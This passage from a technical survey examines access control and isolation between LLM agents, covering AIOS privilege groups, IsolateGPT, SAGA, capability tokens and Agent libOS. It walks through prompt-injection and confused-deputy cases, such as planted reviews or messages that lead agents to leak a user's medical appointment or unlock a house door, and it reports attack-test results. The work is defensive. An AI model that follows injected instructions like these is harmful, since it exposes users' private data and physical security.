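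Suppose the limit is 96 items of equal size and each eviction moves one item. The summariser has saved 88 items, the travel agent 4 and the calendar agent 4, so the total is at the limit. The calendar agent now saves ten more appointments. Each one takes the total to 97, so the code moves one of the calendar agent's items to disk. The table compares the result with separate limits of 32 items per agent, which also add up to 96.

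| Agent | Items saved | In RAM with separate limits | In RAM with one total limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review summariser | 88 | 32 | 88 |
| Travel agent | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Calendar agent | 14 | 14 | 4 |

The summariser caused the shortage but keeps everything in RAM, while the calendar agent can hold at most four notes there until another agent frees space. The calendar agent's other ten notes are still on disk, but if it builds its prompts from whatever is in its block, as the design allows, those appointments are missing from them until something fetches the notes back. Saltzer and Schroeder would class this as denial of use, which the summariser caused by writing only to its own memory.

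A shared total also leaks information. An agent can notice when one of its items has moved to disk, because reading it takes longer. If the summariser knows the limit, it can keep saving notes until this happens, then subtract its own count from 96 to work out how much the other two have stored. Separate limits remove both problems but leave capacity idle, as separate token budgets do.

### Who may read whose notes

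The access manager is built around a hashmap that maps each agent's identifier to its privilege group, the list of agents that may use its data. This data includes the agent's history with the model and its log of tool calls. A privilege group is thus an access-control list for an agent, whereas a file system would have one for each file.

The access manager has three functions. `add_privilege(sid, tid)` puts a source agent, which wants data, into the group of a target agent, which owns the data. `check_access(sid, tid)` answers whether the source is in the target's group. `ask_permission` asks the user to confirm an operation that would be hard to undo, and Mei and colleagues name deletion, overwriting and changes of privilege as examples. With the three agents on the laptop, the design should work like this:

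1. The user wants the travel agent to plan around existing appointments. AIOS asks the user to confirm the change of privilege, then calls `add_privilege(travel, calendar)`.
2. The calendar agent's group now contains the travel agent and nobody else.
3. The travel agent requests the calendar agent's notes. `check_access(travel, calendar)` finds it in the group, and the memory manager returns the notes.
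4. The summariser makes the same request. It is not in the group, so the access manager refuses and the memory manager never receives the request.

If $G(t)$ is the privilege group of agent $t$, the rule is that agent $s$ may use $t$'s data when

$$s = t \quad\text{or}\quad s \in G(t).$$

Membership works in one direction, so adding the travel agent to the calendar agent's group does not let the calendar agent read the travel agent's notes.

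### Reading the published check

The November 2024 code does not implement this rule. Its `check_access` looks up the group stored under `sid`, the requesting agent, and ignores `tid`, so the result cannot depend on whose data the agent requests.

| Agent asking | Agent that owns the data | Intended answer | Answer from the printed code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel agent | Calendar agent | Yes | Some answer, A |
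| Travel agent | Review summariser | No | The same answer, A |
| Review summariser | Calendar agent | No | Some answer, B |
| Review summariser | Travel agent | No | The same answer, B |

No way of filling in the map makes both of the travel agent's rows correct. If A is yes, the travel agent can read everyone's notes, and if A is no, it can't read the calendar it was granted access to.

This is an easy slip to make in a short listing, and the intention is clear. In a later version of the paper, the comment on the same function describes a check on whether the source agent is in the target's group. That version gives only function names, arguments and comments, so it doesn't show whether the working code follows the comment. The AIOS project also announced a major refactor of its code in March 2025, after the version with the slip. The printed function shows how looking under the wrong key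 can void an access rule, but it is weak evidence about the software people now run.

Both versions also lack separate rights to read and to write. Mei and colleagues write that the access manager controls read and write permissions, but the functions have only one kind of membership. With three agents, the map holds one yes or no for each of the six ordered pairs, while separate rights would need twelve values. The travel agent, which the user admitted so that it could read appointments, may therefore also be able to overwrite them. An attacker who takes over the travel agent through a hotel review could then plant false entries in the calendar agent's memory.

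Neither version has a function for removing an agent from a group, so the travel agent keeps its access after the trip is over. If AIOS later gave a deleted agent's identifier to a new agent, the new agent would inherit the old one's group memberships.

AIOS's documentation page, *Access*, outlines a remedy in which each agent would have a static list and a dynamic list. AIOS would create the static list when the user installs the agent, and only the agent's developer could change it. The dynamic list would change as other agents come and go. The page marks both lists as still to be done and describes the access manager as under development.

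It also leaves open whether an agent's list names the agents that may read its data or the agents whose data it may read, which matters for the static list. If the list names permitted readers, the calendar agent's developer decides which agents see appointments, which is ordinary discretionary control. If it names what the agent may read, the third party that wrote the summariser would set the summariser's own permissions.

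### Who may change the groups

The November 2024 table of system calls includes `check_access` and `ask_permission`, and the later version adds `add_privilege`. This call takes a source and a target, but no argument identifying the agent making the request. Unless the kernel adds its own check, the summariser could call `add_privilege(summariser, calendar)` to request the privilege for itself.

The user's confirmation would then be the only obstacle. In the November 2024 list, `ask_permission` takes an agent's identifier and a description of the operation. In the later outline it takes only the operation, so the user may see that an agent is requesting access to the calendar without seeing which one, unless the description includes its name. People also tend to approve such requests without reading them when they get many.

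Mei and colleagues' examples of irreversible operations concern damage to data. A deleted file may be lost permanently, but the later storage manager reduces that risk by keeping up to twenty earlier versions of a file by default and letting agents roll back to one of them. The examples do not include disclosure, which nobody can undo. Once the summariser has read about the oncology appointment and sent that information to a web server, restoring an earlier version of the file does not help. The version history can even harm privacy, because an appointment that the calendar agent removes from a file may still be in an older copy.

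The later storage manager also has a call, `sto_share`, that creates a publicly accessible link to a file. It takes the file's path and, optionally, a collection name, but no recipient. Anyone who holds the link can use it, regardless of what the privilege groups contain, as with Saltzer and Schroeder's tickets. The outline lists no function for withdrawing a link.

### Where a check would have to go

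A correct `check_access` protects data only if another part of the kernel calls it before releasing that data. In the November 2024 code, the memory functions take an agent identifier as an argument but call no check. For example, `mem_read(aid, rid)` identifies only one agent, `aid`. If `aid` is the requesting agent, the call can't request another agent's notes. If it is the owner, the function receives no identifier for the requester and so has nothing to check against the owner's group.

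The scheduler as printed can't perform the missing access check, because its constructor receives the model and the memory, storage and tool managers, but not the access manager. Mei and colleagues also note that access-related calls do not pass through the scheduler. They describe the access manager as checking the map before a request proceeds, so they presumably meant the check to happen between the agent's request and the queue.

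The missing identity is in the agent's name on the system call's thread. A complete version could use that name as the source, look up the owner of the requested note, and apply the membership rule before reading the note. It would have to do the same in the storage manager, since eviction moves notes there. It would also have to apply the rule when a manager takes the call from its queue, because the user may have withdrawn permission while the call was waiting.

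AIOS locks individual files so that two agents can't corrupt a file by writing to it at once, but the locks don't restrict which agents may write to it. An agent whose task doesn't involve the calendar can still wait for the lock on the calendar file and then overwrite the appointments.

### Searching memory without naming an owner

In the later version, agents add, fetch, update and remove single "memory notes", each with its own identifier. Mei and colleagues compare this to working with pointers, numbers that give locations in memory, in a low-level programming language. Hardware checks keep a program's stray pointers out of other programs' data, but the outline for notes has no visible equivalent. `get_memory` takes only a note's identifier, so any check on the caller would have to happen earlier, in the function that receives the whole system call.

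Agents can also search for notes by meaning, which fits privilege groups badly because `check_access` needs a target agent and a search specifies only a subject. According to an automatically generated summary from May 2026, the repository that Mei and colleagues maintain includes an example that stores the fact that the user is allergic to peanuts, then finds it with a search for "food allergies". Search by meaning is valuable because the searching agent doesn't have to know who wrote the note, or even that it exists.

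Access control for such a search has to filter the notes by owner, and when it does so matters. Suppose the store holds two notes from the calendar agent about the oncology appointment and several hundred from the summariser about hotels. The summariser searches for the three notes closest in meaning to "oncology".

| When the kernel filters by owner | What the summariser receives | What it learns |
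|---|---|---|
| Never | Two appointment notes and one hotel note | The appointment |
| After choosing the closest three | One hotel note | Two notes it may not see are about oncology or something near it |
| Before choosing the closest three | Three hotel notes | Nothing from the results |

Filtering after the search keeps forbidden text from the summariser but can still reveal what that text is about. The summariser can search for "dentist", "fertility clinic" and "job interview" and see which subjects return fewer than three notes. Filtering before the search avoids this, although response times may still differ.

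The kernel can also save and read memories on an agent's behalf, through two options that are both off in the repository's example configuration. One saves turns of conversation as memories. The other looks up relevant memories before each call to the model and adds at most five of them to the prompt, within 1,500 tokens. With both on, the calendar agent's notes might appear in the summariser's prompt even though the summariser made no memory call. Since no agent has made a request that the access manager could refuse, the check would have to apply to the agent whose prompt the kernel is filling.

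### One user, several agents

AIOS can now use outside memory products in place of its own store. The configuration that Mei and colleagues provide supports Mem0 and Zep. It specifies a user identifier for Mem0 and a session identifier for Zep, both set to "default".

These identifiers serve a different purpose from the privilege group. A user identifier separates one person's memories from another's, and a session identifier separates those of different conversations. Like the laptop's file permissions, neither separates three agents that work for the same person, unless AIOS also stores the agent's name with each note and filters by it.

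The problem is worse when several people share a kernel. AIOS supports running the kernel on a powerful server while phones and laptops run only the development kit. If such a server used one default user identifier for everybody, the memory product could not tell even different people's notes apart.

Enforcing rules between agents in the AIOS kernel would keep them the same whichever memory product is in use, provided that agents can't contact the store directly. A memory product could enforce the rules itself, but a rule that exists only in that product is lost when an operator switches to another. Operators can switch by editing and reloading the configuration, without restarting the server, and developers can write their own memory products.

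### Names that an agent can choose

All of these rules depend on knowing which agent is making each request. In the later version of AIOS, the development kit sends requests to the kernel over HTTP, on the same machine or across a network. In the examples in the summary of Mei and colleagues' repository, the caller fills in the agent's name and sends no password or key with it. If the kernel accepts that name without verifying it, the summariser can enter the calendar agent's name and the check will treat it as the owner of the appointments, who doesn't need to be in any group.

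The configuration in the summary also has the server accept connections on every network interface, so the program giving a false name could be running on another computer. An operator can put a firewall or a login in front of the server, but to tell the agents apart, the kernel would have to give each one a separate secret when it starts and identify it by that secret instead of by the name in the request.

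That would not be enough for agents that the kernel starts itself, which it downloads from a public hub and runs in a pool of threads. If these threads belong to the kernel's own process, as the summary suggests, an agent's code could call the memory manager directly, or find another agent's secret, without sending an HTTP request.

### What correct privilege groups would guarantee

If AIOS fixed these problems, it would look up the target's group, apply the rule to every read from RAM, disk and search, identify callers by something they can't forge, and let only the user change the groups. It could then guarantee that an agent gets another agent's data through the kernel only if it is in the owner's group when the kernel checks. This would stop the summariser from reading the appointments directly, the most obvious leak in the running example.

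Group membership would still be too coarse. The travel agent needs to know only which days in June are free, but membership in the calendar agent's group covers that agent's entire history, including the user's oncology appointment and the log of every tool call. The user can share all of this or none of it. An access list for each note, with separate read and write rights, would allow narrower access, but someone would have to set the rights on hundreds of notes that the agent writes without supervision. The calendar agent could set them itself, but a prompt injection might then lead it to give other agents access they shouldn't have.

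Nor do privilege groups control what happens after a permitted read. The travel agent might save a note of its own that reads "avoid 14 June, oncology". This note belongs to the travel agent, so the travel agent's group decides who may read it. If the user has admitted the summariser to that group so that it can see which hotels are under consideration, the summariser can read about the appointment there. Each check gives the correct answer:

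$$\text{travel} \in G(\text{calendar}), \qquad \text{summariser} \in G(\text{travel}), \qquad \text{summariser} \notin G(\text{calendar}).$$

The third statement is the one the user cares about, but the summariser gets the information anyway. To prevent this, the restriction would have to keep applying to the text once it is in the travel agent's note, and a map of agents to groups cannot record that.

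The travel agent could ask the calendar agent which days are free and get back only the dates, without reading the history. AIOS has no system call for sending such a request to another agent. The November 2024 list of system calls covers scheduling, the model, memory, storage, tools, context and access, and the later version adds file sharing but not messaging. The repository summary of May 2026 still divides every agent request into four types: model, storage, memory and tools. Two agents on AIOS can leave text for each other in a shared file or in memory. They can also use their own framework's messaging, but the access manager does not mediate those exchanges.

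## Messages between isolated agents

In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) showed how an attacker can use the messages that bypass AIOS's access manager. They ran AutoGen, a framework for groups of agents, on AIOS. One agent controlled a house's locks. Another, a third-party web search agent, had hidden instructions to ask the lock agent to open the front door before each search. AutoGen broadcasts messages to every agent, so when the user ran a search, the lock agent received the search agent's request and unlocked the door.

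The search agent had no access to the lock tool, but a check on that tool would still have passed because the agent that called it was allowed to use it. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own authority on behalf of another program that lacks it. Ji and colleagues also carried out the attack on AIOS with MetaGPT, whose agents message one another directly.

Alternatively, agents can share nothing by default and send every message through a broker, a trusted program that can block it.

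### How many channels there are to control

Each of $n$ agents can send to $n-1$ others, which gives $n(n-1)$ directed pairs. In a peer-to-peer system, any pair may communicate directly, so each needs a check. Broadcasting uses a single shared channel, but every message reaches all the other agents, so all $n(n-1)$ routes are open at once. With a broker, each agent has one connection, which goes to the broker.

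| Agents | Directed pairs | Connections to a broker |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 100 |

A broker reduces the number of places that need a check, but someone still has to decide which of the 9,900 pairs may communicate. Refusing messages by default makes this manageable. On the laptop, the user might allow only two of the six pairs, so that the travel agent can send questions to the calendar agent and the summariser. All the agents share the broker, so a fault in it affects every one of them.

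### A hub with isolated spokes

Wu, Roesner and colleagues (2024) built such a system, *IsolateGPT*, and presented it at the NDSS conference in 2025. (They are a different team from the Wu and colleagues who recovered prompts from a shared cache.) IsolateGPT runs each third-party application in a "spoke", a separate process with its own model session and memory. The host operating system limits the system calls, processor time and memory that a spoke can use, and the spoke can contact only its own application's internet domain. A central "hub" interacts with the user and carries messages between spokes. In the running example, each of the three agents would be a spoke.

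The hub and every spoke contain an operator, a program that follows a fixed procedure and uses no model. Only operators exchange messages, so an instruction hidden in a message can't make the program delivering it skip a step. The hub also has a memory of the user's interactions with all the applications, and a planner, which is a model that works out which applications a request needs.

Suppose the user writes, "Find me a flight to Paris on a day in June when I'm free." The planner picks the travel agent as the main application and the calendar agent as a helper. With the user's permission, the hub passes the travel agent the request and any stored details it needs. The exchange then goes as follows:

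1. The travel agent's model sees that it needs the free days. It has a list of the functions that applications can offer, but no information about which applications the user has installed. Its operator asks the hub for the function "find free days".
2. The hub finds the calendar agent, or lets the user choose if several applications offer the function. It returns a temporary identifier for the calendar agent and the formats for the exchange. Here, a request must contain a start date and an end date, and a reply must be a list of dates.
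3. The travel agent's operator, with help from its model, fills in 1 June and 30 June. It sends the hub the identifier, the name of the function and the two dates.
4. The hub relays the request to the calendar agent's operator.
5. That operator checks the format and passes the request to its own model, which looks up the appointments. The operator then checks that the answer is a list of dates and sends it to the hub.
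6. The hub relays the list to the travel agent's operator, which checks the format again before its model receives the dates.

The user has to approve the request for the function, the message itself and the reply. Each approval can apply once, for the session or permanently, and a permanent one covers all exchanges between the two spokes. Sending data to an outside server also needs permission. The user has to confirm irreversible actions, such as paying for the flight, every time.

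Because the reply can contain only a list of dates, the travel agent learns which days are free but never sees the word "oncology". AIOS's privilege groups could not achieve this. If the calendar agent's developer had defined the reply as free text, the model could have added the reason for each busy day, and the field could also have carried an attacker's instructions. IsolateGPT does not check such fields automatically and relies on the user to read them.

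The hub compares each request with its own plan to help the user decide whether to grant permission. Suppose a planted hotel review makes the summariser ask the calendar for appointments when the user wanted only a summary. The calendar is not in the plan, so the permission dialog includes a warning. The planner works from the user's request, the application descriptions and the hub's memory, and finishes before any spoke reads the review.

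### Attacks, completed tasks and delay

Wu and colleagues tested IsolateGPT with 1,598 attacks. They took 1,054 from InjecAgent, a benchmark of malicious instructions hidden in tool results, and added 544 that try to steal data from the system's own memory. For comparison, they built VanillaGPT, which has the same features but runs all applications together. Both systems used GPT-4.

| Aim of the attack | Attacks | Succeeded without isolation | Led IsolateGPT to ask the user |
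|---|---|---|---|
| Take over another application | 510 | 10–29% | 0–9% |
| Steal another application's data | 544 | 33–36% | 14–19% |
| Steal data from system memory | 544 | 2–6% | 0–5% |
| All | 1,598 | 20.2% | 7.6% |

The ranges cover different kinds of harm, such as financial and physical. The last two columns measure different things, because an attack on IsolateGPT could succeed only if the user granted permission. Its success rate would be zero if the user always refused and up to 7.6 per cent if the user always agreed. Every permission dialog in these attacks carried a warning. Wu and colleagues assumed that users would refuse when they saw the warning, but did not test this with real users. The low figures for VanillaGPT show that GPT-4 recognised many of the attacks unaided.

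Ji and colleagues designed two attacks for IsolateGPT, set in a smart home where a guest tries to get the front door opened. In the first, they planted instructions in a database that the hub consulted. The hub followed them and opened the door, since nothing isolates it from what it reads. In the second, the homeowner asked the system to read a message and then grant access to a new guest. For requests with several steps, the hub uses an extra spoke that has no application of its own, and IsolateGPT did not check that spoke's permissions in detail. The planted text reached the spoke in the first step, and the spoke opened the door without a warning. Both attacks worked because a check was missing, and neither broke the isolation between applications.

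The two teams also disagree about how well IsolateGPT completes ordinary tasks. In Wu and colleagues' tests it matched VanillaGPT, completing every task correctly when the applications worked independently and 95 per cent of 21 tasks that required cooperation. Ji and colleagues found that its task success rate fell by up to 34 per cent, and that it raised false alarms in up to 20 per cent of cases when tasks used several tools. Their results call for some caution because they were comparing IsolateGPT with their own system. But Wu and colleagues' test with many applications was easy, since each application typed one letter of the alphabet to help spell out a given text. The false alarms also affect security, because users who get used to dismissing warnings may let through the attacks behind the 7.6 per cent.

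Isolation also slowed the system down, mostly when applications had to work together:

| Request | Number | Average time without isolation | Average time with IsolateGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No application | 42 | 19.5 s | 21.4 s |
| One application | 20 | 32.0 s | 39.2 s |
| Several applications | 20 | 30.3 s | 65.3 s |
| Cooperating applications | 21 | 24.7 s | 49.3 s |

Wu and colleagues report that IsolateGPT added less than 30 per cent to the time taken for three-quarters of the requests. That figure is a poor measure of the delay from cooperation, because 62 of the 103 requests needed at most one application. When applications cooperated, the average time doubled. Nearly all of the increase came from planning and retrieving memory, which the hub and each spoke do separately. The tests started every spoke afresh, so a system that kept its spokes running would be faster. They also granted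 permissions automatically, so the times exclude how long a person would take to read the dialogs. On a sample of a tenth of the requests, IsolateGPT cost 1.85 times as much to run.

### Who is asking, and on whose behalf

Before delivering a message, a broker must determine which agent sent it, whom that agent is working for, and whether the recipient accepts messages from it. IsolateGPT's hub can identify the sender easily because it starts each spoke itself and communicates with it through the host operating system. The spoke doesn't identify itself, so it can't give a false name, as an AIOS agent may be able to. All the spokes work for one user, who decides whether the recipient accepts the sender's messages.

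This arrangement doesn't work when the agents belong to different people. Suppose the user is travelling with a colleague, and the travel agent needs to ask the colleague's calendar agent for free days. *SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for such cases. Its central service, the Provider, keeps a register of people and their agents. People can register only after an outside service confirms their identity. They then register their agents and sign each agent's network address and keys, which ties the agent to its owner.

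The owner also writes a contact policy for each agent. The colleague's policy might allow the user's travel agent to make 15 contacts and any calendar agent at the same company to make 10. If several rules match a sender, the most specific one applies, and if none matches, the Provider refuses. To make contact, the agents take these steps:

1. The travel agent asks the Provider for access to the colleague's calendar agent. The Provider checks the policy and the number of contacts left, and supplies the calendar agent's address and a single one-time key. It then reduces the number by one.
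2. The travel agent checks the colleague's signatures on the address and the key, then connects directly to the calendar agent. Each agent verifies the other's certificate.
3. The travel agent presents the one-time key, and both agents compute a shared secret from it.
4. The calendar agent issues a token, encrypted with that secret. The token contains an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the travel agent's public key. The travel agent attaches it to every request, and the calendar agent rejects it if it has expired, has reached its limit or comes from any other sender.

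The shared secret in the third step comes from a Diffie–Hellman exchange. In its simplest form, the calendar agent keeps a secret number $x$ and publishes $g^x \bmod p$ as the one-time key, where $p$ is a large prime number and $g$ is a number known to everyone. The travel agent keeps a secret $y$ and publishes $g^y \bmod p$. Each agent raises the other's public number to the power of its own secret, and both get the same result:

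$$(g^y)^x \equiv (g^x)^y \equiv g^{xy} \pmod p$$

The Provider sees only the public numbers, and nobody knows a practical way to compute $g^{xy}$ from them.

SAGA therefore uses a broker to introduce agents, but not to carry their messages. This keeps the content private and avoids a bottleneck, but the Provider can't check the format of a message as IsolateGPT's hub does. If each token is good for $Q$ requests, Syros and colleagues put the added time for $m$ requests at

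$$c(m) = (\text{RTT} + t_{\text{crypto}})\left\lceil \frac{m}{Q} \right\rceil$$

where RTT is the time for a message to travel to the Provider and back, and $t_{\text{crypto}}$, the time for cryptography, was about 7 milliseconds. The brackets round up to a whole number of tokens. With ten requests per token, and the two agents and the Provider on three continents, SAGA added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds. A larger $Q$ reduces the delay but lets a hijacked agent send more requests before it has to return to the Provider. In the example, 15 contacts with ten requests each allow the travel agent at most 150 requests before the colleague has to renew its allowance.

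Syros and colleagues tried eight attacks on SAGA, including using a stolen token, impersonating another agent and contacting an agent without the policy's permission. SAGA blocked seven of them. In the eighth, the malicious agent held a valid token of its own and could communicate until the token ran out. A travel agent that an attacker has taken over through a hotel review could do the same, because its identity is still genuine.

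### When the registry itself is compromised

SAGA's guarantees depend on the Provider following the rules. *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* (Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru, 2026) examines what an attacker who controls the Provider can do. (Oprea and Nita-Rotaru also worked on SAGA.) The attacker could register an agent without checking its owner's identity, so nobody could trace the agent's actions to a person. The attacker could also issue one-time keys to agents that the policy excludes, or ignore an owner's order to deactivate an agent.

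Laws and colleagues tested several defences. The strongest runs many copies of the Provider and requires enough of them to agree on every operation, so that a few compromised copies can't change the outcome. Its throughput for the most common requests was about 1 per cent of ordinary SAGA's. Monitoring the Provider's logs preserved about 95 per cent of the original throughput, and having agents send it test requests preserved about 85 per cent. Those two methods detect misbehaviour but can't prevent it, so some harm may happen before it is detected.

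AgentKernel, the design by Zou and colleagues, also has a central registry, which signs an identity card for each agent that records its developer, its code, its operator and where it runs. The private key that matches the card stays in a kernel on the agent's machine. The agent never receives this key and has to ask the kernel to sign on its behalf. A SAGA agent, by contrast, holds its own keys and can give copies to another program, which then has the same access. A hijacked AgentKernel agent could presumably still request signatures while it runs, but it would have no key to pass on.

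When two agents meet, the kernel checks both cards and issues a session token limited to what both cards allow. The registry signs every card, so an attacker who obtained its signing key could forge a valid card for any agent. Zou and colleagues describe the registry as a single point of trust, and their security argument assumes its key is safe. They suggest dividing the key among several parties or publishing a log of all issued cards, but leave both for later work. They have not yet published thorough measurements of AgentKernel's speed or security.

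SAGA's design divides this trust further, because an outside authority certifies each owner's key and the owners sign for their agents. In the version Syros and colleagues tested, however, that authority was part of the Provider.

The three agents on the laptop have little need for a registry, since a kernel that runs each agent in its own process can already identify the sender of each message. A registry becomes useful when the user's agents have to interact with other people's agents.

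### What MCP and A2A leave open

Developers often connect agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which links an agent to tools, and Google's A2A protocol, which links agents to one another. MCP also connects agents to each other when the tool is itself an agent.

A2A and MCP both have some built-in security, although Laws and colleagues write that neither does. According to Syros and colleagues, A2A in 2025 already provided for encrypted connections, verifiable identifiers and the login methods used on the web. MCP has had an optional authorisation scheme, based on the web standard OAuth, since March 2025. Syros and colleagues' more specific criticism is that A2A has no way to state or enforce which agents may contact a given agent, or to supervise that contact as it happens.

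Developers have to add these parts themselves. The colleague's calendar agent can use a login to identify which account is connecting, but someone still has to decide whether the travel agent may ask about June, how many times it may ask, and who has to approve.

A protocol also does not extend one system's checks to the agent at the other end. Zou and colleagues give the example of OpenFang, a program that runs agents and checks the permissions of every agent it hosts. When OpenFang forwards a request to an outside agent over A2A or MCP, it cannot control that agent's model calls, memory or tools.

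### What a known sender is worth

If the broker identifies senders reliably and the agents have no other way to reach one another, a recipient gets messages only from known agents and only through channels that the policy allows. In the attack on the house, the lock agent would have received the search agent's request only if the user had allowed the two to communicate. The guarantee does not cover what a permitted message contains, or how much of its authority a sender should pass on when it delegates a task.

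Restricting communication also prevents some useful cooperation between agents. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests, a user gave a medical application his name, email address and an account of his recent heart surgery, then asked a travel application to book a flight. VanillaGPT passed all of this to the travel application, including the surgery. IsolateGPT asked before sharing the stored details, and the user refused. This kept the surgery private, but it also withheld his name and email address, so the booking failed and he had to enter them again.

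Fixed message formats have a similar drawback. The travel agent can ask for free days because the calendar agent's developer provided a function for that. If the only cheap flight leaves on the day of a dental check-up, the travel agent can't ask whether the check-up could move unless the developer provided a function for that too.

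## Limiting and delegating authority

Suppose the broker lets the travel agent query the review summariser. The user has added the travel agent to the calendar agent's privilege group, but has not added the summariser. When the travel agent asks about hotels, the summariser returns three reviews and asks it to look up the user's plans for 14 June and send the details, so that the summariser's next search can find somewhere nearby. The request seems helpful, so the travel agent reads the calendar and mentions the user's oncology appointment in its next question to the summariser.

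Every check passes, because the travel agent is allowed to read the calendar and write to the summariser. The travel agent is a confused deputy, like the lock agent that opened the front door. Norm Hardy named the problem in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). His example was a compiler that had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file for its debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to change that file, but the operating system checked the compiler's rights instead of the user's.

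A check on the immediate caller uses only the caller's identity, the resource and the operation. If the user asks for a trip planned around existing appointments, the travel agent requests to read the calendar. If the summariser is behind the request, all three inputs are the same, so no access list can allow one request and refuse the other.

### Narrower rights for each task

Hardy's remedy was capabilities, or unforgeable tickets. A user would give the compiler a ticket for the output file, and the compiler would use it to write the output. A user without a ticket for the billing file could not direct output there.

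This works less well for LLM agents. The compiler's programmer could decide in advance which ticket each operation uses. In an agent, the model chooses each action with both the user's request and the summariser's reply in its context, so it may use its own ticket to follow an instruction in that reply. Capabilities can still limit the damage by giving the agent fewer tickets to misuse.

When an agent delegates work to a child, a capability system lets it pass on its rights unchanged or narrowed, but never widened. This is called attenuation:

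$$C_{\text{child}} \subseteq C_{\text{parent}}$$

The travel agent might hold rights to read June's appointments, search two booking sites and charge the card. It could start a child agent to compare hotels and give it only the right to search the booking sites. A malicious review could mislead the child about hotels, but could not get it to read the calendar directly. The same is true of any agents the child starts, because each agent's rights are a subset of its parent's.

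If the delegate runs on another machine, it has to carry its rights with it. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, a design that uses tokens called macaroons. Any holder can add restrictions to a macaroon, but nobody can remove them. A model may choose the scope of the first token. Cryptography prevents later holders from widening that scope, but it doesn't correct a first token that was too broad.

Attenuation is also not enough to enforce limits that agents use up. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that may buy one item and delegates to two purchasing agents, each of which may also buy one. Neither has more authority than the first agent, but together they can buy two items. To prevent this, the agents need a shared record, and the system has to check the remaining allowance and reserve part of it in a single step. Otherwise both agents could reserve the last item.

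Retries cause similar trouble, because a purchase may have gone through even though the reply never arrived. Ordinary software can repeat the request with the same identifier, which lets the shop recognise a duplicate. An agent may instead reword the request, split it or try another shop, and then the identifier no longer prevents a duplicate purchase.

Capabilities can also remain in force after the task they were granted for ends. A task ceiling limits what an agent may do during the current task, so the agent may take only actions that both its capabilities and the ceiling allow. If the task is to compare hotels, the ceiling can exclude payments even though the travel agent still holds the right to charge the card.

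### The admission rule in Agent libOS

Zhang's Agent libOS combines these limits. It carries out request $r$ from process $p$ only if six conditions hold at once:

$$\text{live}(p) \land \text{cap}(C_p,r) \land \text{ceiling}(M_p,r) \land \text{policyOrHuman}(p,r) \land \text{budget}(p,r) \land \text{primitive}(r)$$

Here $C_p$ is the set of capabilities the process holds, and $M_p$ is its task ceiling. Suppose the travel agent wants to pay a hotel deposit.

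| Condition | What it requires | How the payment could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live process | The requesting process is still active | The user has cancelled the trip and ended the process |
| Capability | The process has the right to perform this operation on this resource | The travel agent may view payments but not make them |
| Task ceiling | The operation is within the limits of the task | The task is only to compare hotels |
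| Policy or approval | A fixed rule allows the operation, or a person approves it | The rule requires the user's consent, and the user refuses |
| Budget | Enough calls, data, tokens or processor time remain | The agent has used up its tool calls |
| Defined primitive | The request goes through one of the runtime's own operations | The agent tries to send the payment service a command of its own |

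An operation must meet every condition, so a payment for which the travel agent has no capability fails even if the user approves it. After an approval, Agent libOS returns to the original operation and checks the agent, the resource, the arguments and the ceiling again. The travel agent therefore can't have the user approve a deposit of €100 and then charge €1,000.

Requiring agents to use a defined primitive matters because many programs accept more commands than a filter can anticipate. Git, which tracks versions of files, has options and settings that can make it run other programs or send files elsewhere. Agent libOS gives agents a fixed set of Git operations and doesn't let them supply arbitrary arguments. A person must approve each use of a destructive operation.

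Agent libOS counts what a child agent uses against its own budget and those of all its ancestors, so an agent can't increase its budget by starting more children. Before contacting an outside service, it records the action and reserves any limited-use permission the action needs. If a laptop crashes after sending a payment request, Agent libOS marks the outcome as unknown, treats a single-use permission as used and does not resend the request automatically.

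The task ceiling is weaker by default than the formula implies, because it restricts a process only if the operator has written an explicit manifest for the task or the process has inherited limits from one. Otherwise, Agent libOS creates a record that does not limit any rights the operator grants later. The manifest is also easy to get wrong because, in the current format, an empty list of permitted outside effects forbids them all, while omitting the list adds no restriction.

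The rule also does not eliminate the confused deputy problem. The six conditions apply to the travel agent, and reading the calendar can satisfy all of them if the agent's task is to plan around the user's appointments. Zhang acknowledges that injected text may still lead an agent into a harmful action that the task's policy permits. A separate rule in Agent libOS controls where the agent may send the appointment afterwards.

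### New tools without new rights

Agents can acquire tools while they work. In Agent libOS, an agent can load a skill (a package of instructions and tools), write a tool itself, find a remote service, start a child or restore an earlier state. Any of these may add to the actions that the model can request. Zhang's rule is that a larger set of visible actions $A_p$ never by itself implies more authority over existing resources, $C_p^{\text{ext}}$, or a looser task ceiling:

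$$\Delta^+A_p \not\Rightarrow \Delta^+C_p^{\text{ext}}, \qquad \Delta^+A_p \not\Rightarrow \Delta^+M_p$$

$\Delta^+$ means an expansion. For example, the travel agent might load a "calendar tidying" skill with a tool for deleting events. The model can now request a deletion, but the request fails because the agent has no capability to delete events. If the agent writes its own deletion tool, its code must make the same kind of system call and fails the same check.

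Authority can still grow in three ways. An agent that creates a new object in memory may get the right to use it. A trusted package may start with a private copy of some files and receive rights to that copy only. The operator may also grant more rights later if no explicit ceiling applies.

The exception for new objects is reasonable, since an agent could do little if it couldn't read its own notes. But a new note can contain secret information copied from elsewhere. If the travel agent copies the oncology appointment into a note, its right to the note also gives it access to that information.

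### What the Agent libOS tests show

Zhang tested the runtime on 33 tasks with scripted plans, so no model chose the actions. The scripts tried to cross boundaries through files, memory, child processes, new tools and remote services. The full system passed the safety check on all 33 tasks. None of the 119 effects was unauthorised, and it refused no permitted action. Zhang also ran the tasks with simpler wrappers and with one protection removed at a time.

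| Version | Tasks passing the safety check | Unauthorised effects |
|---|---|---|
| Full Agent libOS | 33 of 33 | 0 of 119 |
| Direct tool calls | 13 of 33 | 20 of 29 |
| Wrapper that asks for confirmation | 13 of 33 | 20 of 64 |
| Without approval at the primitive | 33 of 33 | 0 of 118 |
| Without separate memory areas | 31 of 33 | 2 of 121 |
| Without attenuation for copied processes | 32 of 33 | 1 of 120 |

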